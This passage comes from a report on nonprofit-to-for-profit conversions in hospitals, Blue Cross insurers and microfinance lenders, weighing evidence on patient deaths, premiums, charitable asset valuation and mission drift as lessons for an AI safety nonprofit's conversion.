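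Joynt and her coauthors suggested why older studies had found more deaths. The earlier conversions took place before Hospital Compare, a national program for monitoring hospital quality, and before consumer groups such as Leapfrog had much influence. A hospital that cut costs too deeply in 1990 could expect few outsiders to notice. If this explanation is right, it is encouraging for AI safety, because better measurement can provide some of the protection that nonprofit status does.

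Public monitoring can't be the whole explanation, though, because deaths also rose after another set of ownership changes. In *The Impact of Privatization*, Duggan, Gupta and colleagues (2023) studied 258 public hospitals that were privatized between 2000 and 2018. The revised version reports more deaths among patients aged 65 and over. Deaths also rose among people aged 55 to 64, particularly in low-income areas. The researchers attribute about 920 additional deaths a year to these privatizations by the end of the period, against annual savings for local governments of $694 million, or roughly $750,000 per additional death.

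Governments, not nonprofits, sold these hospitals, and a private operator can be a nonprofit as well as a company. In an earlier study, which Sloan reviews, Duggan examined how hospitals responded when California started paying them extra if they treated many poor patients. Private hospitals responded in much the same way whether or not they were nonprofits, but public hospitals behaved differently. Leaving government ownership may therefore change a hospital more than going from nonprofit to for-profit does. The deaths that Duggan and colleagues found are a serious warning about cost-cutting in general, but weaker evidence about what happens when a charity becomes a company.

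### Free care and poorer patients

Sloan describes a study by Thorpe and colleagues of uncompensated care, which is free care plus unpaid patient bills. When nonprofit hospitals became for-profit, uncompensated care fell from 5.3% to 4.7% of revenue, or by about $400,000 per hospital. It fell further when public hospitals became for-profit, from 5.2% to 2.7%, or by about $800,000 per hospital.

In Sloan's own data, however, converted hospitals were as likely as before to admit people without insurance or with Medicaid, the public program for people on low incomes. But he counted only patients who stayed in the hospital, while Thorpe and colleagues counted spending on all patients. The two studies could both be right if hospitals admitted the same kinds of people as before but gave less free care in their clinics and emergency rooms.

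*Corporate behavior when running the firm for stakeholders* (2023) offers some support for that reading. It covers 509 conversions between 1991 and 2019, including those of public hospitals. About half of American states have laws that make conversion harder, for instance by requiring the attorney general's approval. The paper scores each state from 0 to 3 by how many such hurdles it has, uses the score to predict which hospitals will convert, and then tests whether care changed along with the predicted conversions. A hospital's losses don't determine its state's laws, so this should separate the effect of converting from the effect of financial distress.

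By this method, for-profit conversion reduced emergency room visits and spending, the number of Medicaid patients, and social work services. Converted hospitals performed more of the profitable kinds of surgery, and emergency rooms at nearby nonprofits became busier. The method assumes that the laws affect patients only by making conversions more or less likely. That may not be true, because an attorney general who can block a sale can also bargain over its terms. The results are still the best available evidence that conversion itself, and not just financial trouble, leads hospitals to drop unprofitable services.

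Privatized public hospitals also treated fewer poor patients. The earlier version of the paper by Duggan and colleagues gives the most detail. The hospitals had been losing about 4% of revenue before privatization. Afterward they treated 8.4% fewer patients overall, but nearly 15% fewer with Medicaid, which tends to pay less than other insurers. Neighboring hospitals did not make up the difference, and Medicaid admissions across the surrounding area fell by about 4%. The fall was 12% in areas where a few hospitals dominated, and the researchers found none in more competitive areas, which fits the prediction about market power.

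### Private equity and other buyers

Private equity firms buy companies with investors' money and usually aim to sell them within three to seven years. If a strong profit motive harms patients, the harm should be easy to see at hospitals they buy. One study found that adverse events such as falls and infections increased by 25.4% at these hospitals, compared with other hospitals. *Corporate Profits and the Health of Americans* (Biglan, Prinz and Fishbein, 2026) cites this study in an argument for public insurance. Other research found that fewer heart-attack patients died after such purchases.

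*The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health* (Jiao, 2025) examined Medicaid-covered births at 66 hospitals that private equity firms bought between 2014 and 2018. The hospitals' share of Medicaid births in their areas fell by 12%. The fall appeared to be larger in states where Medicaid paid especially little compared with private insurers, but the estimates for each group of states were not significant. Among women who gave birth at these hospitals, Jiao found no significant change in severe complications, length of stay or cesarean sections among low-risk mothers.

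Of the 66 hospitals sold, 45 were already for-profit and 17 were nonprofits, so most of these sales were not conversions. The nonprofits' share of Medicaid births fell by 15%, compared with 6% at the hospitals that were already for-profit. The difference is suggestive, but the group of nonprofits is small.

In primary care, private equity has done little measurable harm so far. *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* (Dixit, Philips and colleagues, 2026) compared 24,397 Medicare patients whose doctors' practices had been sold to private equity firms with 121,939 similar patients. Hospital stays did not change significantly, including stays that good primary care might have prevented. Emergency visits fell by about 1.4%, but not every method of analysis confirmed that result. The main analysis stopped a year and a half after each sale, which may be too soon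 for neglected chronic illness to put people in the hospital. Many of the sellers were doctors who owned their practices, so they already had a profit motive.

German hospitals provide the clearest example of a benefit. *Hospital acquisitions and 30-day mortality after acute myocardial infarction and stroke* (Bayindir, Busse and Schreyögg, 2026) compared 125 hospitals that were acquired between 2012 and 2016 with 821 that were not. Over the next three years, the share of heart attack patients who died within 30 days fell by 1.24 percentage points at the acquired hospitals relative to the others, from an average of about 13%. The acquired hospitals also became more likely to run a cardiac catheterization laboratory, where doctors can open blocked arteries. Stroke deaths did not change significantly, perhaps because stroke care depends more on coordination between teams than on a single piece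 of equipment.

German hospitals receive fixed prices for treatment, so a new owner can't raise them. A struggling hospital may be unable to afford a laboratory, and Bayindir and colleagues think the acquisitions helped by bringing in capital. That supports Apollo's argument that outside money can pay for safety work a nonprofit could not afford. But the study covers all changes of owner and doesn't separate the buyers by type, so it isn't evidence that for-profit ownership helps. About 41% of the acquired hospitals were already for-profit before the sale.

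### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement disappears once one checks who sold and who bought.

| Study | Years studied | Owner before | Owner after | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picone and colleagues | 1984–1995 | Government or nonprofit | For-profit | Rose for at least 1–2 years |
| Farsi | 1990–1998 | Nonprofit | For-profit | Rose for heart attacks (weak evidence), unchanged for heart failure |
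| Joynt, Orav and Jha | 2000s | Nonprofit | For-profit | Unchanged |
| Duggan and colleagues | 2000–2018 | Government | Private, including nonprofit | Rose |
| Bayindir and colleagues | 2009–2019 | Mixed | All types | Fell for heart attacks, no clear change for stroke |

The German and privatization studies cover other kinds of sale, so they don't contradict the work on nonprofit conversions. The remaining conflict is between Picone and colleagues, who found more deaths, and Joynt and her coauthors, who did not.

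Financial distress may account for part of it. Joynt and her coauthors matched hospitals by size, teaching status and location, but the converting hospitals were in worse financial shape than their matches, which could bias the comparison in either direction. Sloan makes a related point about closure, which could leave a town with no hospital. Even a conversion that lowers quality may be better for patients than that.

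The two studies also cover different periods, and public monitoring may have made later owners more careful. The difference in results could also be due to chance, since the earlier result is based on so few patients. It seems most likely that conversion did some harm in the 1980s and 1990s, probably less than 9 points, and that the average nonprofit conversion after 2000 did little or no harm to older patients' survival.

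Individual hospitals also differed a good deal from the average. Sloan describes a for-profit company that bought a hospital with a high death rate in one local market and improved it. Companies that bought three teaching hospitals kept up their teaching, partly because the sale contracts required them to spend money on it and on charity care.

### Hidden quality and dropped clients

The hospital evidence only partly supports the prediction that quality falls most where customers can't see it. Picone and colleagues expected profit-seeking hospitals to protect patients during the first few weeks, when outsiders can easily connect a death with the hospital, and to neglect care whose effects show up months later. When they compared each hospital with its own past, only the estimate for deaths within a year was statistically significant, which seems to fit. But about 9% of the patients in the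 study died within 30 days and 27% within a year, so the estimated rises of 3.1 and 9.2 percentage points are both increases of about a third. Early deaths seem to have risen in the same proportion as later ones, which one would not expect if hospitals had cut only the care that outsiders couldn't easily judge.

*Corporate behavior when running the firm for stakeholders* found that patient satisfaction fell after conversion. This doesn't fit the prediction well either, because a hospital that spent less on hidden care and used the savings for pleasant rooms should have kept its patients happy.

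Sloan reports research by Silverman and Skinner on how hospitals billed Medicare for pneumonia and other respiratory infections, which could be placed in cheaper or more expensive categories. Between 1989 and 1996, the share of cases in the most expensive category grew by 10 percentage points at hospitals that stayed nonprofit and by 37 points at those that became for-profit. Medicare could not easily check whether each patient was ill enough to belong in that category. However, Picone and colleagues found no general rise in Medicare payments per stay, so the shift toward the most expensive category may have been limited to certain illnesses.

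Nursing homes, Hansmann's original example, also declined on some measures of quality after becoming for-profit in the United States and Sweden, according to *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care*. The homes that chose to convert may have differed from the others in ways researchers could not measure. At fertility clinics, by contrast, success rates rose after acquisition. According to Jiao, the researchers who studied these clinics attribute the rise to their patients, most of whom pay for themselves and are relatively well informed, so owners gain by investing in quality.

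Comparisons between existing hospitals point the same way but are weaker evidence. In *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction*, slightly fewer heart-attack patients died during their first stay at for-profit hospitals than at nonprofits (6.3% against 6.5%), but more were unexpectedly readmitted within a month. In *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, 71% of nurses at for-profit hospitals said staffing was unsafe, compared with 54% at nonprofits. Neither comparison tracks hospitals as their ownership changes, and location can distort both. When McClellan and Staiger compared heart patients' survival at nonprofit and for-profit hospitals, about half of the difference disappeared after they accounted for county.

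The prediction that sellers will drop unprofitable clients has stronger support. Uncompensated care fell in the study by Thorpe and colleagues, and hospitals treated fewer Medicaid patients after conversions, privatizations and private equity purchases. The main evidence against the prediction is Sloan's finding on admissions and the steady share of poor patients that Joynt and her coauthors reported. But the poor patients in Joynt's study had Medicare as well as Medicaid, so hospitals had less to gain from avoiding them than from avoiding patients with Medicaid alone. Joynt and her coauthors also had no reliable measure of charity care and said they could not rule out a decrease.

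Jiao's results also support the warning that a study of quality alone can miss this kind of drift. The acquired hospitals' share of Medicaid births fell, but care for the women who gave birth there did not measurably change.

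## What happened to premiums and charitable assets when Blue Cross plans converted?

Health insurers are a better test of market power than hospitals, because some Blue Cross plans dominated their markets when they converted and others did not. The conversions also forced states to decide who should get the wealth a charity has built up over decades of tax breaks.

American hospitals set up the first Blue Cross plans around 1930, when they had empty beds and many patients could not pay. A typical plan charged 50 cents to $2 a month for 21 days of hospital care (Lieber 2017, *Does Health Insurance Coverage Fall when Nonprofit Insurers Become For-Profits?*). States let the plans operate as nonprofits and exempted them from taxes. In return, the plans were supposed to be insurers of last resort, covering people other companies turned away or would insure only at very high prices. Blue Shield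 plans did the same for doctors' services.

Many plans charged everyone in an area the same premium, a practice called community rating. That became harder in the 1960s, when commercial insurers began offering lower prices to healthy customers. The plans lost their federal tax exemption in 1987, though many kept their state tax breaks. In 1994, the Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association changed its bylaws to let members become publicly traded companies. Conversion made it easier to raise capital and to merge across state lines. *An Economic Analysis of Health Plan Conversions* (Beaulieu, 2004) counted fourteen conversions over roughly the next decade. Some converted plans, notably WellPoint (originally Blue Cross of California), later bought others.

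### Premiums rose where the plan was dominant

*Does It Matter if Your Health Insurer Is For Profit?* (Dafny, 2019) studied conversions in 11 states, covering 28 local markets. Across the converted markets as a whole, premiums did not change significantly. But where the converting plan had a large share of customers, both the plan and its rivals raised premiums. Medicaid enrollment also rose in those markets, probably because some families gave up private insurance.

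The table gives estimates from Dafny's online appendix, which compares converted markets with others across 47 states. The estimates cover employer plans in which the insurer pays the medical bills. The premium index averaged about 190. An asterisk marks changes that are significant at the 5% level.

| Change in premium index | All converted markets | Plan had a smaller share | Plan had a larger share |
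|---|---|---|---|
| All insurers | +1.6 | −4.4 | +18.1* |
| Blue Cross plans | +11.0 | +5.0 | +26.8* |
| Rivals | +1.4 | −5.4 | +20.0* |

In markets where the plan had a larger share, premiums rose by nearly 10% overall and by about 15% at the Blue Cross plans themselves. Most of this increase doesn't show up in the average across all markets because it was offset by a small and uncertain fall in markets where the plan had a smaller share. The figures imply that those markets made up nearly three-quarters of the average by weight.

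The timing also points to conversion as the cause. In the markets with a larger share, premiums had not moved significantly before conversion. They were about 10 points higher after one year, 15 after two and 23 from the third year on. Leaving out any one state made little difference to the results. Dafny found no sign that quality improved.

The appendix shows that some of the plans were already mutuals, which belong to their policyholders, when they became for-profit. It also shows that premiums rose after those conversions, but where plans went straight from nonprofit to for-profit, the estimate is a 14-point fall, which is not statistically significant. Like a nonprofit, a mutual has no outside shareholders, so the increases still fit the idea that shareholders push prices up, but they are weaker evidence about what happens when a charity converts directly into a for-profit company.

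An earlier version of *Does it Matter if Your Health Insurer is For-Profit?* reported that medical spending shifted toward rival insurers after conversions. If converted plans were shedding sicker customers to these rivals, the rivals would have needed higher premiums to cover their costs. That would not explain why the converted plans raised their own premiums, so market power remains the better explanation for their increases.

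Lieber's study suggests that converted plans did become choosier. It covers 16 states because it includes earlier conversions and plans that moved most of their assets into a for-profit subsidiary. Five years after a conversion, the share of working-age adults with any health insurance was 1.4 percentage points higher than Lieber would have expected without it, or about a million more people across those states. Coverage did not rise similarly in states where regulators had blocked a conversion, which makes it less likely that plans chose to convert where coverage was about to grow.

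But coverage rose only among healthy people without disabilities, and only in markets where insurers could charge sicker people more. Lieber concludes that the plans probably insured riskier customers before they converted than after. Conversion may therefore have increased coverage overall while making insurance harder to get for the people Blue Cross was supposed to protect.

### Conversion as an event or a process

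Early research was more reassuring. *The Impact of Blue Cross Conversions on Accessibility, Affordability, and the Public Interest* (Hall and Conover, 2003) found little evidence that converted plans had raised premiums faster than medical costs or sharply changed their rules about whom to insure. Their most visible change was to bargain harder with doctors and hospitals over fees. Hall and Conover concluded that conversions had not seriously harmed access or affordability at the state level, but warned that this record was not a reliable guide to what would happen in any particular state.

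Dafny's findings don't necessarily contradict Hall and Conover's. Lieber dates the conversions in Dafny's 11 states to between 2001 and 2003. Premiums took about three years to rise fully, so Hall and Conover wrote too early to see the increases. Statewide measures can also hide a problem in one local market. In related research for North Carolina, quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Blue Cross reorganizations in N.C., N.J. prompt fears on premiums, service*, Hall and Conover had warned that premiums might rise where Blue Cross plans had considerable market power and regulators did less to control rates.

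Hall and Conover also argued that conversion is a process rather than an event, according to The Milbank Quarterly's *In This Issue*. A nonprofit can adopt a company's goals years before it changes its legal form, and the legal change may then make little further difference. Before-and-after studies can therefore understate the effect of becoming commercial. Suppose a plan preparing for a sale raises premiums 6% more than similar plans do, then another 2% after it converts. A study that measures from the conversion date will find an effect of 2%, although the whole shift raised premiums by about 8%.

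CareFirst, which ran the Blue Cross plans in Maryland, Delaware and Washington, D.C., had changed a great deal before it applied in January 2002 to become a for-profit and sell itself to WellPoint. The Maryland Insurance Administration (2003) reviewed the proposal and found that management had told the board in October 1999 that CareFirst was "not the insurer of last resort" and was leaving unprofitable parts of the market. When CareFirst's chief executive, William Jews, was asked how his duties differed from those of WellPoint's chief executive, he replied that "the responsibilities were the same."

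The board's records match what customers experienced. CareFirst closed a managed-care plan called FreeState and made its members apply to another CareFirst plan, BlueChoice, which had stricter health requirements. Thousands of people who had become ill since joining FreeState did not qualify. CareFirst offered them a high-deductible policy that it sold to people who could not get other coverage, and enrollment in such policies across the state rose from 3,853 in 2000 to 5,828 in 2001. This was legal, but Maryland's legislature closed the loophole in its next session.

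William Jews, CareFirst's chief executive, defended the general change of direction. In testimony that Beaulieu quotes, he argued that Medicare and Medicaid had taken over the job of insuring people whom nobody else would cover, and that competition had forced Blue Cross plans to give up community rating to survive. But nonprofit plans in neighboring Pennsylvania were still subsidizing coverage for individuals and had built up large surpluses. One, Independence Blue Cross, expected to spend more than $18 million on these subsidies in 2003. The Maryland Insurance Administration acknowledged that Pennsylvania's market may have been easier, but CareFirst's board never looked into it.

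If a nonprofit has already abandoned its mission, blocking its conversion could let it keep its tax breaks. Beaulieu points out that the public might do better to let such a plan convert and put the proceeds into a foundation, or to reform how the nonprofit is run. Because drift can precede conversion, researchers should start measuring early. Apollo sold evaluations while it was still a nonprofit, so a comparison that begins at its conversion would miss any drift those sales had already caused.

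### Putting a price on a charity

Regulators often treated a plan's assets as public property that had to go to another organization serving the public. When Blue Cross of California converted, $3.2 billion went to create two health foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation. But in 1995 Georgia passed a law that helped the state's plan argue that it had no obligation to use its assets for public benefit, The American Prospect reported at the time.

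CareFirst proposed to become a stock company and issue all its shares to charitable foundations in Maryland, Delaware and Washington. WellPoint would then buy the shares from the foundations for cash, so everything the public received for CareFirst would depend on the price of those shares.

Nobody trades shares in a nonprofit, so appraisers have to estimate what they would be worth. The Blackstone Group, an investment firm advising Maryland's regulator, used four methods:

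- It added up the cash CareFirst could be expected to generate, counting money in later years for less.
- It repeated that calculation with half of the gains that WellPoint expected from the merger.
- It looked at the stock prices of similar insurers, then added 20% to 30% because a buyer pays extra for control.
- It looked at what buyers had paid for comparable insurers.

In August 2002 these methods gave values from $1.35 billion to $2.25 billion. By February 2003 Blackstone had settled on $1.45 billion to $1.65 billion, partly because stock prices had fallen. Comparable insurers had gone from trading at 17.1 times their annual earnings to 13.3 times. For an insurer earning $100 million a year, that change alone would cut the estimate from $1.71 billion to $1.33 billion, before any premium for control.

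Appraisers also disagree about what to count. Schramm (2001), in *Blue Cross Conversion*, argued that the usual methods overlook what the public has put into a plan. In 2000 Maryland's plan saved about $13 million in premium taxes and another $31 million through discounted hospital rates. According to Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets*, when Premera, the Blue Cross plan in Washington State and Alaska, sought to convert, it did not explain whether its valuation would include the Blue Cross trademark, its contracts with doctors and hospitals, or its subscriber list. The same questions arise when a company buys a charity's software and research, as Apollo did.

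A low sale price costs the public money even if customers keep the same coverage at the same premium. WellPoint's final offer for CareFirst was $1.37 billion, which was $80 million below the bottom of Blackstone's range and $280 million below the top. Consultants to the Maryland Insurance Administration estimated that a $1 billion foundation could spend at least $40 million a year, or 4% of its endowment. At that rate, the shortfall would have cost the foundations about $3 million to $11 million a year in grants, to the benefit of WellPoint's shareholders. By the consultants' figures, that is enough to subsidize insurance for 1,000 to 3,400 people whom insurers consider too sick to cover.

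Insiders have the most to gain from a low price when they are the buyers. In 1991 the board of Health Net, a nonprofit health plan in California, sold it for $127 million to a group that included the board's chairman. The investment bank Salomon Brothers had valued the plan at $250 million to $300 million, and outsiders had offered as much as $300 million.

Even when the buyer pays a fair price, the proceeds may not replace what the charity did. The consultants found that foundations created by conversions rarely subsidized insurance, because even the largest had too little money to make much difference. About two-thirds of their grants went to organizations providing care, typically in amounts under $50,000. Grants of that size can fill particular gaps, such as dental care in a rural county, but they can't replace an insurer with two million customers in Maryland. Proceeds can also go to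 other purposes, as when Wisconsin's went to medical schools and New York directed part of its proceeds to hospital workers' pay.

### Why Maryland rejected CareFirst's conversion

On March 5, 2003, Maryland's insurance commissioner, Steven Larsen, rejected CareFirst's proposed conversion and sale. State law barred any conversion that did not secure fair value for the public or that rewarded executives for completing it, and Larsen found that the proposal violated both rules.

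CareFirst's board had invited bids without first finding out what the company was worth. A rival bidder, Trigon, opened with the price that WellPoint eventually agreed to pay. Trigon was prepared to go higher, but CareFirst never asked it to and instead encouraged WellPoint to raise its bid to match. Similar bids made it easier to negotiate over other matters, including executives' bonuses and Jews's future role. The investment bank that told the board the price was fair stood to earn $13 million, a fee that depended largely on reaching that conclusion.

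Under the original deal, CareFirst's executives would have received more than $68 million, money that WellPoint acknowledged it would otherwise have paid for the company itself. The companies later replaced these payments with bonuses for staying on after the sale. Larsen found that the new bonuses also broke the law, because the executives would already receive salaries, performance bonuses and stock for their work at WellPoint.

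Larsen also faulted the board for ignoring CareFirst's founding purpose, which was to provide insurance at "minimum cost and expense." CareFirst could already afford the investments it needed in products and technology, but the board had accepted management's argument that it needed more capital to compete. The company lacked money mainly for buying other insurers, and it already had almost three times the market share of its nearest competitor in Maryland.

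Larsen could not reach a firm conclusion about how the sale would have affected access to care, because WellPoint refused to share its pricing methods or its rules for accepting customers, even in confidence. The ruling is strong evidence of how a charity's leaders can mishandle a sale, but not of what a for-profit CareFirst would have done.

ThinkAdvisor's *WellPoint Gives Up On CareFirst Deal* (2003) reported that WellPoint would not appeal Maryland's decision to block the deal. Blocking the sale left the people who had turned CareFirst toward profit in charge, so lawmakers had to change the board as well. A new law reaffirmed CareFirst's nonprofit mission and required it to replace 10 of its 12 Maryland directors, according to KFF Health News' *Judge Approves Agreement Allowing CareFirst To Continue To Use Blue Cross Blue Shield Trademark*. Legislators also banned any conversion for five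 years, American Medical News (2006) reported, and Delaware's regulators ordered their state's plan to separate from CareFirst.

### Reorganizing without converting

Some Blue Cross plans have since sought the freedom of a for-profit company while remaining nonprofits. In 2023 Blue Cross NC, North Carolina's largest health insurer, asked legislators to let it set up a nonprofit parent company. The Assembly reported that the bill, as it stood that spring, would let the insurer move reserves to the parent, which could then buy other businesses without oversight from the state's insurance department. Blue Cross NC had a surplus of about $4.6 billion. It argued that it needed to move faster to compete with national insurers, which were buying medical practices and pharmacy businesses, and it denied any interest in becoming a for-profit.

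A North Carolina law dating from an earlier dispute required Blue Cross NC, if it ever went through an ordinary conversion, to fund a foundation worth 100% of the company's fair market value. The 2023 bill would have the foundation draw on the parent company's assets instead. Peter Kolbe, formerly the insurance department's chief lawyer on the issue, warned that this could leave less money for the public and suggested explicitly counting the parent and all its subsidiaries. Barak Richman, a law professor at Duke University, was more open to the plan. He understood the worry about acquisitions but saw value in an insurer strong enough to compete in a market where hospitals were also buying medical practices.

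An AI safety nonprofit could likewise move its money and software into commercial subsidiaries without converting, and a safeguard that applies only on conversion would then protect very little.

New Jersey allowed Horizon, the state's largest health insurer, to become a nonprofit mutual holding company, a change Horizon wanted so that it could invest more in technology and other programs. In return, Horizon accepted 11 conditions and agreed to pay the state $1.25 billion over 25 years, including $600 million up front, InsuranceNewsNet reported. Because the rest comes later, the commitment is worth less than $1.25 billion paid at once. If Horizon paid the remaining $650 million in equal yearly amounts, and money a year away is worth about 5% less than money now, the total would be worth roughly $970 million at the start.

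The payment was meant to make up for lost tax revenue, not to hand over the full value of a charity. A coalition of activists sued to overturn the approval, arguing that the state had not done enough to protect Horizon's charitable assets or to check its claim that the change would not raise premiums.

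## Did microfinance charities stop serving the poor when they became banks?

Microfinance lenders make small loans, usually without collateral, to people whom ordinary banks turn away. The best-known pioneer is Muhammad Yunus, who shared the 2006 Nobel Peace Prize with Grameen Bank of Bangladesh. Most early lenders were charities that relied on grants, and many have since become companies owned by shareholders. These charities were founded to lend to the poor, so any that stop doing so have abandoned their original purpose.

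*Stemming the Tide of Mission Drift* (Frank 2008), a study for the nonprofit network Women's World Banking, gives three usual reasons why microfinance charities become banks. They want commercial funding, and they expect outside owners and regulators to improve their management. They also want to offer savings accounts, but in most countries a nonprofit may not take voluntary deposits.

Few lenders publish their clients' incomes, so researchers usually look for drift by tracking the average loan size and the share of borrowers who are women. Poorer people tend to borrow less, and small loans are expensive for their size. If a loan costs $50 a year to administer, a lender has to charge 50% interest on $100 to cover it, but only 5% on $1,000. A lender under pressure to make a profit therefore has a reason to prefer larger loans. Women tend to run smaller businesses than men, and many lenders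 set out specifically to serve them.

Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch (2009) note in *Microfinance Meets the Market* that both measures correlate with lenders' own reports of how poor their clients are. The measures are therefore a reasonable way to tell a lender serving the very poor from one serving established shopkeepers, but they are less reliable for judging whether a single lender has changed.

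### Compartamos sells its shares

Compartamos began in 1990 as a Mexican nonprofit lending to poor women, mainly in the countryside. It received $4.3 million in grants and very cheap loans over its first decade, according to CGAP (2007), a consortium of aid donors that had given Compartamos $2 million. By 2000 Compartamos had about 60,000 borrowers. The nonprofit then moved its lending into a for-profit finance company, which could raise commercial money, and kept a large stake in the company.

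The company was extremely profitable, with returns on shareholders' equity averaging more than 53% a year after 2000. In 2005 its interest income equaled 86% of its outstanding loans, and a tax on interest brought the cost to borrowers to about 100% a year. The company reinvested over 80% of its profits in growth, and by the end of 2006 it had 616,000 borrowers.

On April 20, 2007, the shareholders sold 30% of the bank to the public for about $450 million. They had paid roughly $6 million for all their shares between 1998 and 2000, so their return was about 100% a year for eight years. Most of the buyers were ordinary commercial investors. The bank received nothing from the sale, because the shareholders were selling shares they already held.

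| Seller | Stake before the sale | Approximate proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| The founding charity | 39.2% | Over $100 million |
| ACCION, an American nonprofit | 18.1% | $135 million |
| International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank | 10.6% | $40 million |
| Directors, managers and other private investors | 32.2% | Over $150 million |

CGAP concluded that grant money had not ended up in private hands. Donors had given almost all of it to nonprofits, which kept the shares they bought with it and the gains on those shares. The founding charity planned to spend its proceeds mainly on health and nutrition for poor Mexicans. Keeping shares also avoided some of the difficulty Blue Cross regulators had in valuing a charity, because a charity that holds shares gains if the business turns out to be worth more than expected.

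But owning shares also gave the charity a reason to want high profits. Together, the founding charity, ACCION and the International Finance Corporation held two-thirds of the company, and CGAP asked why they had not pressed harder for lower interest rates. They may have held back because higher profits gave them more to spend on their other good works. CGAP also criticized itself for making its 1996 grant without conditions on future interest rates or profits. It had assumed that the founders' motives, and later competition, would keep both reasonable.

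### Did Compartamos need such high profits?

Yunus said he was "shocked" by the sale and predicted a backlash against microfinance. According to Cull and colleagues, he believed that Compartamos had become the kind of moneylender Grameen set out to replace, and that microfinance lenders should be businesses driven by a social mission. The company's supporters replied that profits had let it serve hundreds of thousands of people whose other options were worse. They also hoped the sale would attract far more private money to microfinance than donors could provide.

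High profits explain only part of the interest rate. In 2005, Compartamos earned 88 cents for each dollar on loan, including a little from investments. About 36 cents covered running costs, 14 cents the cost of borrowed money, 11 cents taxes and 3 cents bad loans, and the remaining 24 cents or so was profit. CGAP calculated that if the company had accepted the 15% return on equity typical of Mexican banks, its interest income could have fallen from 86% of loans to 68%. A woman who owed $440 (the average loan in 2006) all year would have saved about $80.

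CGAP defended high charges during the nonprofit years. At that time, borrowers were in effect paying for the lender to reach other poor women, and the ban on distributing profits kept any surplus in the charity. After 2000, about a third of the surplus belonged to private investors.

Compartamos did grow faster, from an average of 24% a year between 1996 and 2000 to 46% a year between 2000 and 2006. It is doubtful that this required such high profits, because public agencies and socially motivated funds were by then competing to invest in successful microfinance lenders. Compartamos also had only $1.35 of debt for each dollar of equity, so it could probably have borrowed more. It wanted commercial investors because it hoped to convince Mexico's financial sector that microfinance was real banking. Selling new shares to social investors would also have diluted the existing owners' control.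 CGAP acknowledged that it did not know the details of these decisions, but found it hard to see how they differed from those of a company simply maximizing its profits.

Lewis (2007), in *What Would Leland Stanford Do?*, questioned the argument that high prices would eventually attract competitors and bring prices down. He asked why current borrowers should overpay so that future borrowers could have the same opportunity. Competition can be slow to arrive, and he doubted that some regions would ever have enough customers for two lenders.

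In Mexico, prices came down. Three and a half years after the sale, a Compartamos insider reported in CGAP's *Are We Drifting Yet?* that the company's average interest rate had dropped to 68% before tax. Its number of clients had grown to 1.75 million, and the Mexican microfinance market had grown from about one million customers to 3.8 million. The company's return on equity had fallen by a quarter but was still 41%. The company had reason to present its record favorably, but these figures are the opposite of what many critics expected. An analysis published by the Center for Global Development found that by 2009 Compartamos's prices were about average for Mexican lenders making loans of similar size.

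The company's defense also depends on how much its loans help borrowers. In *Microcredit Impacts*, Angelucci, Karlan and Zinman (2015) tested this with a randomized trial of Compartamos's expansion into new communities, where it lent at 110% a year. They used more than 16,000 household surveys to compare communities where it expanded with communities where it didn't. After an average of 27 months, they found no transformative effect on any of 37 outcomes, including income, spending and well-being, though some estimates were imprecise. An earlier draft, *Win Some Lose Some?*, described the average effects as "some good and little harm."

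The trial weakens both sides' arguments. Reaching another million borrowers is a smaller achievement if the loans do not change their lives much, but the trial also found little sign that expensive credit was ruining people. It does not address the complaint about price, because it compared access to expensive loans with no access. A borrower who would have taken the loan anyway would still have been better off paying $80 less.

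### Lenders that converted

Compartamos was unusual in earning far higher returns than most lenders. *From NGOs to Banks* (D'Espallier, Goedecke and colleagues, 2017) studied 66 lenders that went from nonprofit to shareholder ownership. It used data from before each conversion to predict what would have happened if the lender had not converted, taking account of the lender's size, age and number of borrowers, and of national income. It then compared the predictions with the actual figures for up to seven years after conversion.

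Borrowing became cheaper on average. In the 2016 working paper by D'Espallier, Goedecke and colleagues, lenders' interest income fell from 39.5% of loans to 33.6%, and the researchers attribute 3.9 percentage points of that decline to conversion. Running costs also fell, and the average number of savers rose from about 8,000 to 53,000. These results contrast with the premium increases at dominant Blue Cross plans. New owners don't always raise prices, especially if the lender faces competition or a regulator that limits its charges.

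Over the same period, the average loan grew from $566 to $1,368. This simply compares the years before and after conversion, so it includes any growth that would have happened anyway. The larger loans also make the fall in interest harder to interpret. Suppose a lender that makes only small loans at 40% moves half its money into large loans at 25%. Its average rate falls to 32.5%, although nobody with a small loan pays any less. D'Espallier and colleagues could not tell whether new or existing clients had benefited more.

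The study has no comparison group of lenders that stayed nonprofit, so its conclusions depend on how well the predictions work. Interest income had already begun to fall about three years before conversion. The researchers tried to account for earlier trends, but a lender preparing to become a bank may start changing its prices and clients well before it legally converts, as CareFirst did.

Frank studied 27 lenders, most of which had converted, between 2002 and 2006, and matched them with about 25 similar lenders that had stayed nonprofit. The share of women among the converted lenders' borrowers fell from 88% two years before conversion to 60% four years after. It rose slightly at the nonprofits.

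That fall probably overstates the effect of conversion. The comparison runs from two years before conversion to four years after, a span of seven calendar years, but Frank had only five years of data. No lender could appear at both ends, so some of the fall may reflect differences between lenders that converted early and lenders that converted late. Frank also ran a statistical test of whether conversion caused the changes, but the sample was too small to give a clear answer.

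Frank reports that converted lenders served more women even as women's share of borrowers fell. The average converted lender grew from 35,000 borrowers to 131,000, while the average nonprofit grew from 40,000 to 82,000. Even if women's share fell from 88% to 60%, the converted lender would have gone from about 31,000 women to 79,000. Their share may have fallen partly because charities usually lend to groups, most of whose members are women, whereas many regulated lenders offer only individual loans.

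*Institutional transformation and mission drift in microfinance* (Wagenaar, 2012) uses a much larger sample of 1,558 lenders in 102 countries between 1996 and 2010, including 43 nonprofits that became for-profit. Wagenaar compared lenders with their own earlier records and adjusted for their size, age and finances. After conversion, average loans grew relative to national income, and the share of borrowers who were women fell by about 4 percentage points. That fall is much smaller than the one Frank found, and Wagenaar's method is better suited to measuring it.

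Conversion usually brings shareholders, a new license and closer supervision all at once, and any of these could push a lender toward larger loans. Sixteen nonprofits in Wagenaar's sample changed their type of license but stayed nonprofit, and their loans did not grow significantly. This suggests that the profit motive matters for loan size, although sixteen lenders are too few to rule out an effect of licensing. She could not clearly separate the effects of the profit motive and licensing on the share of borrowers who were women.

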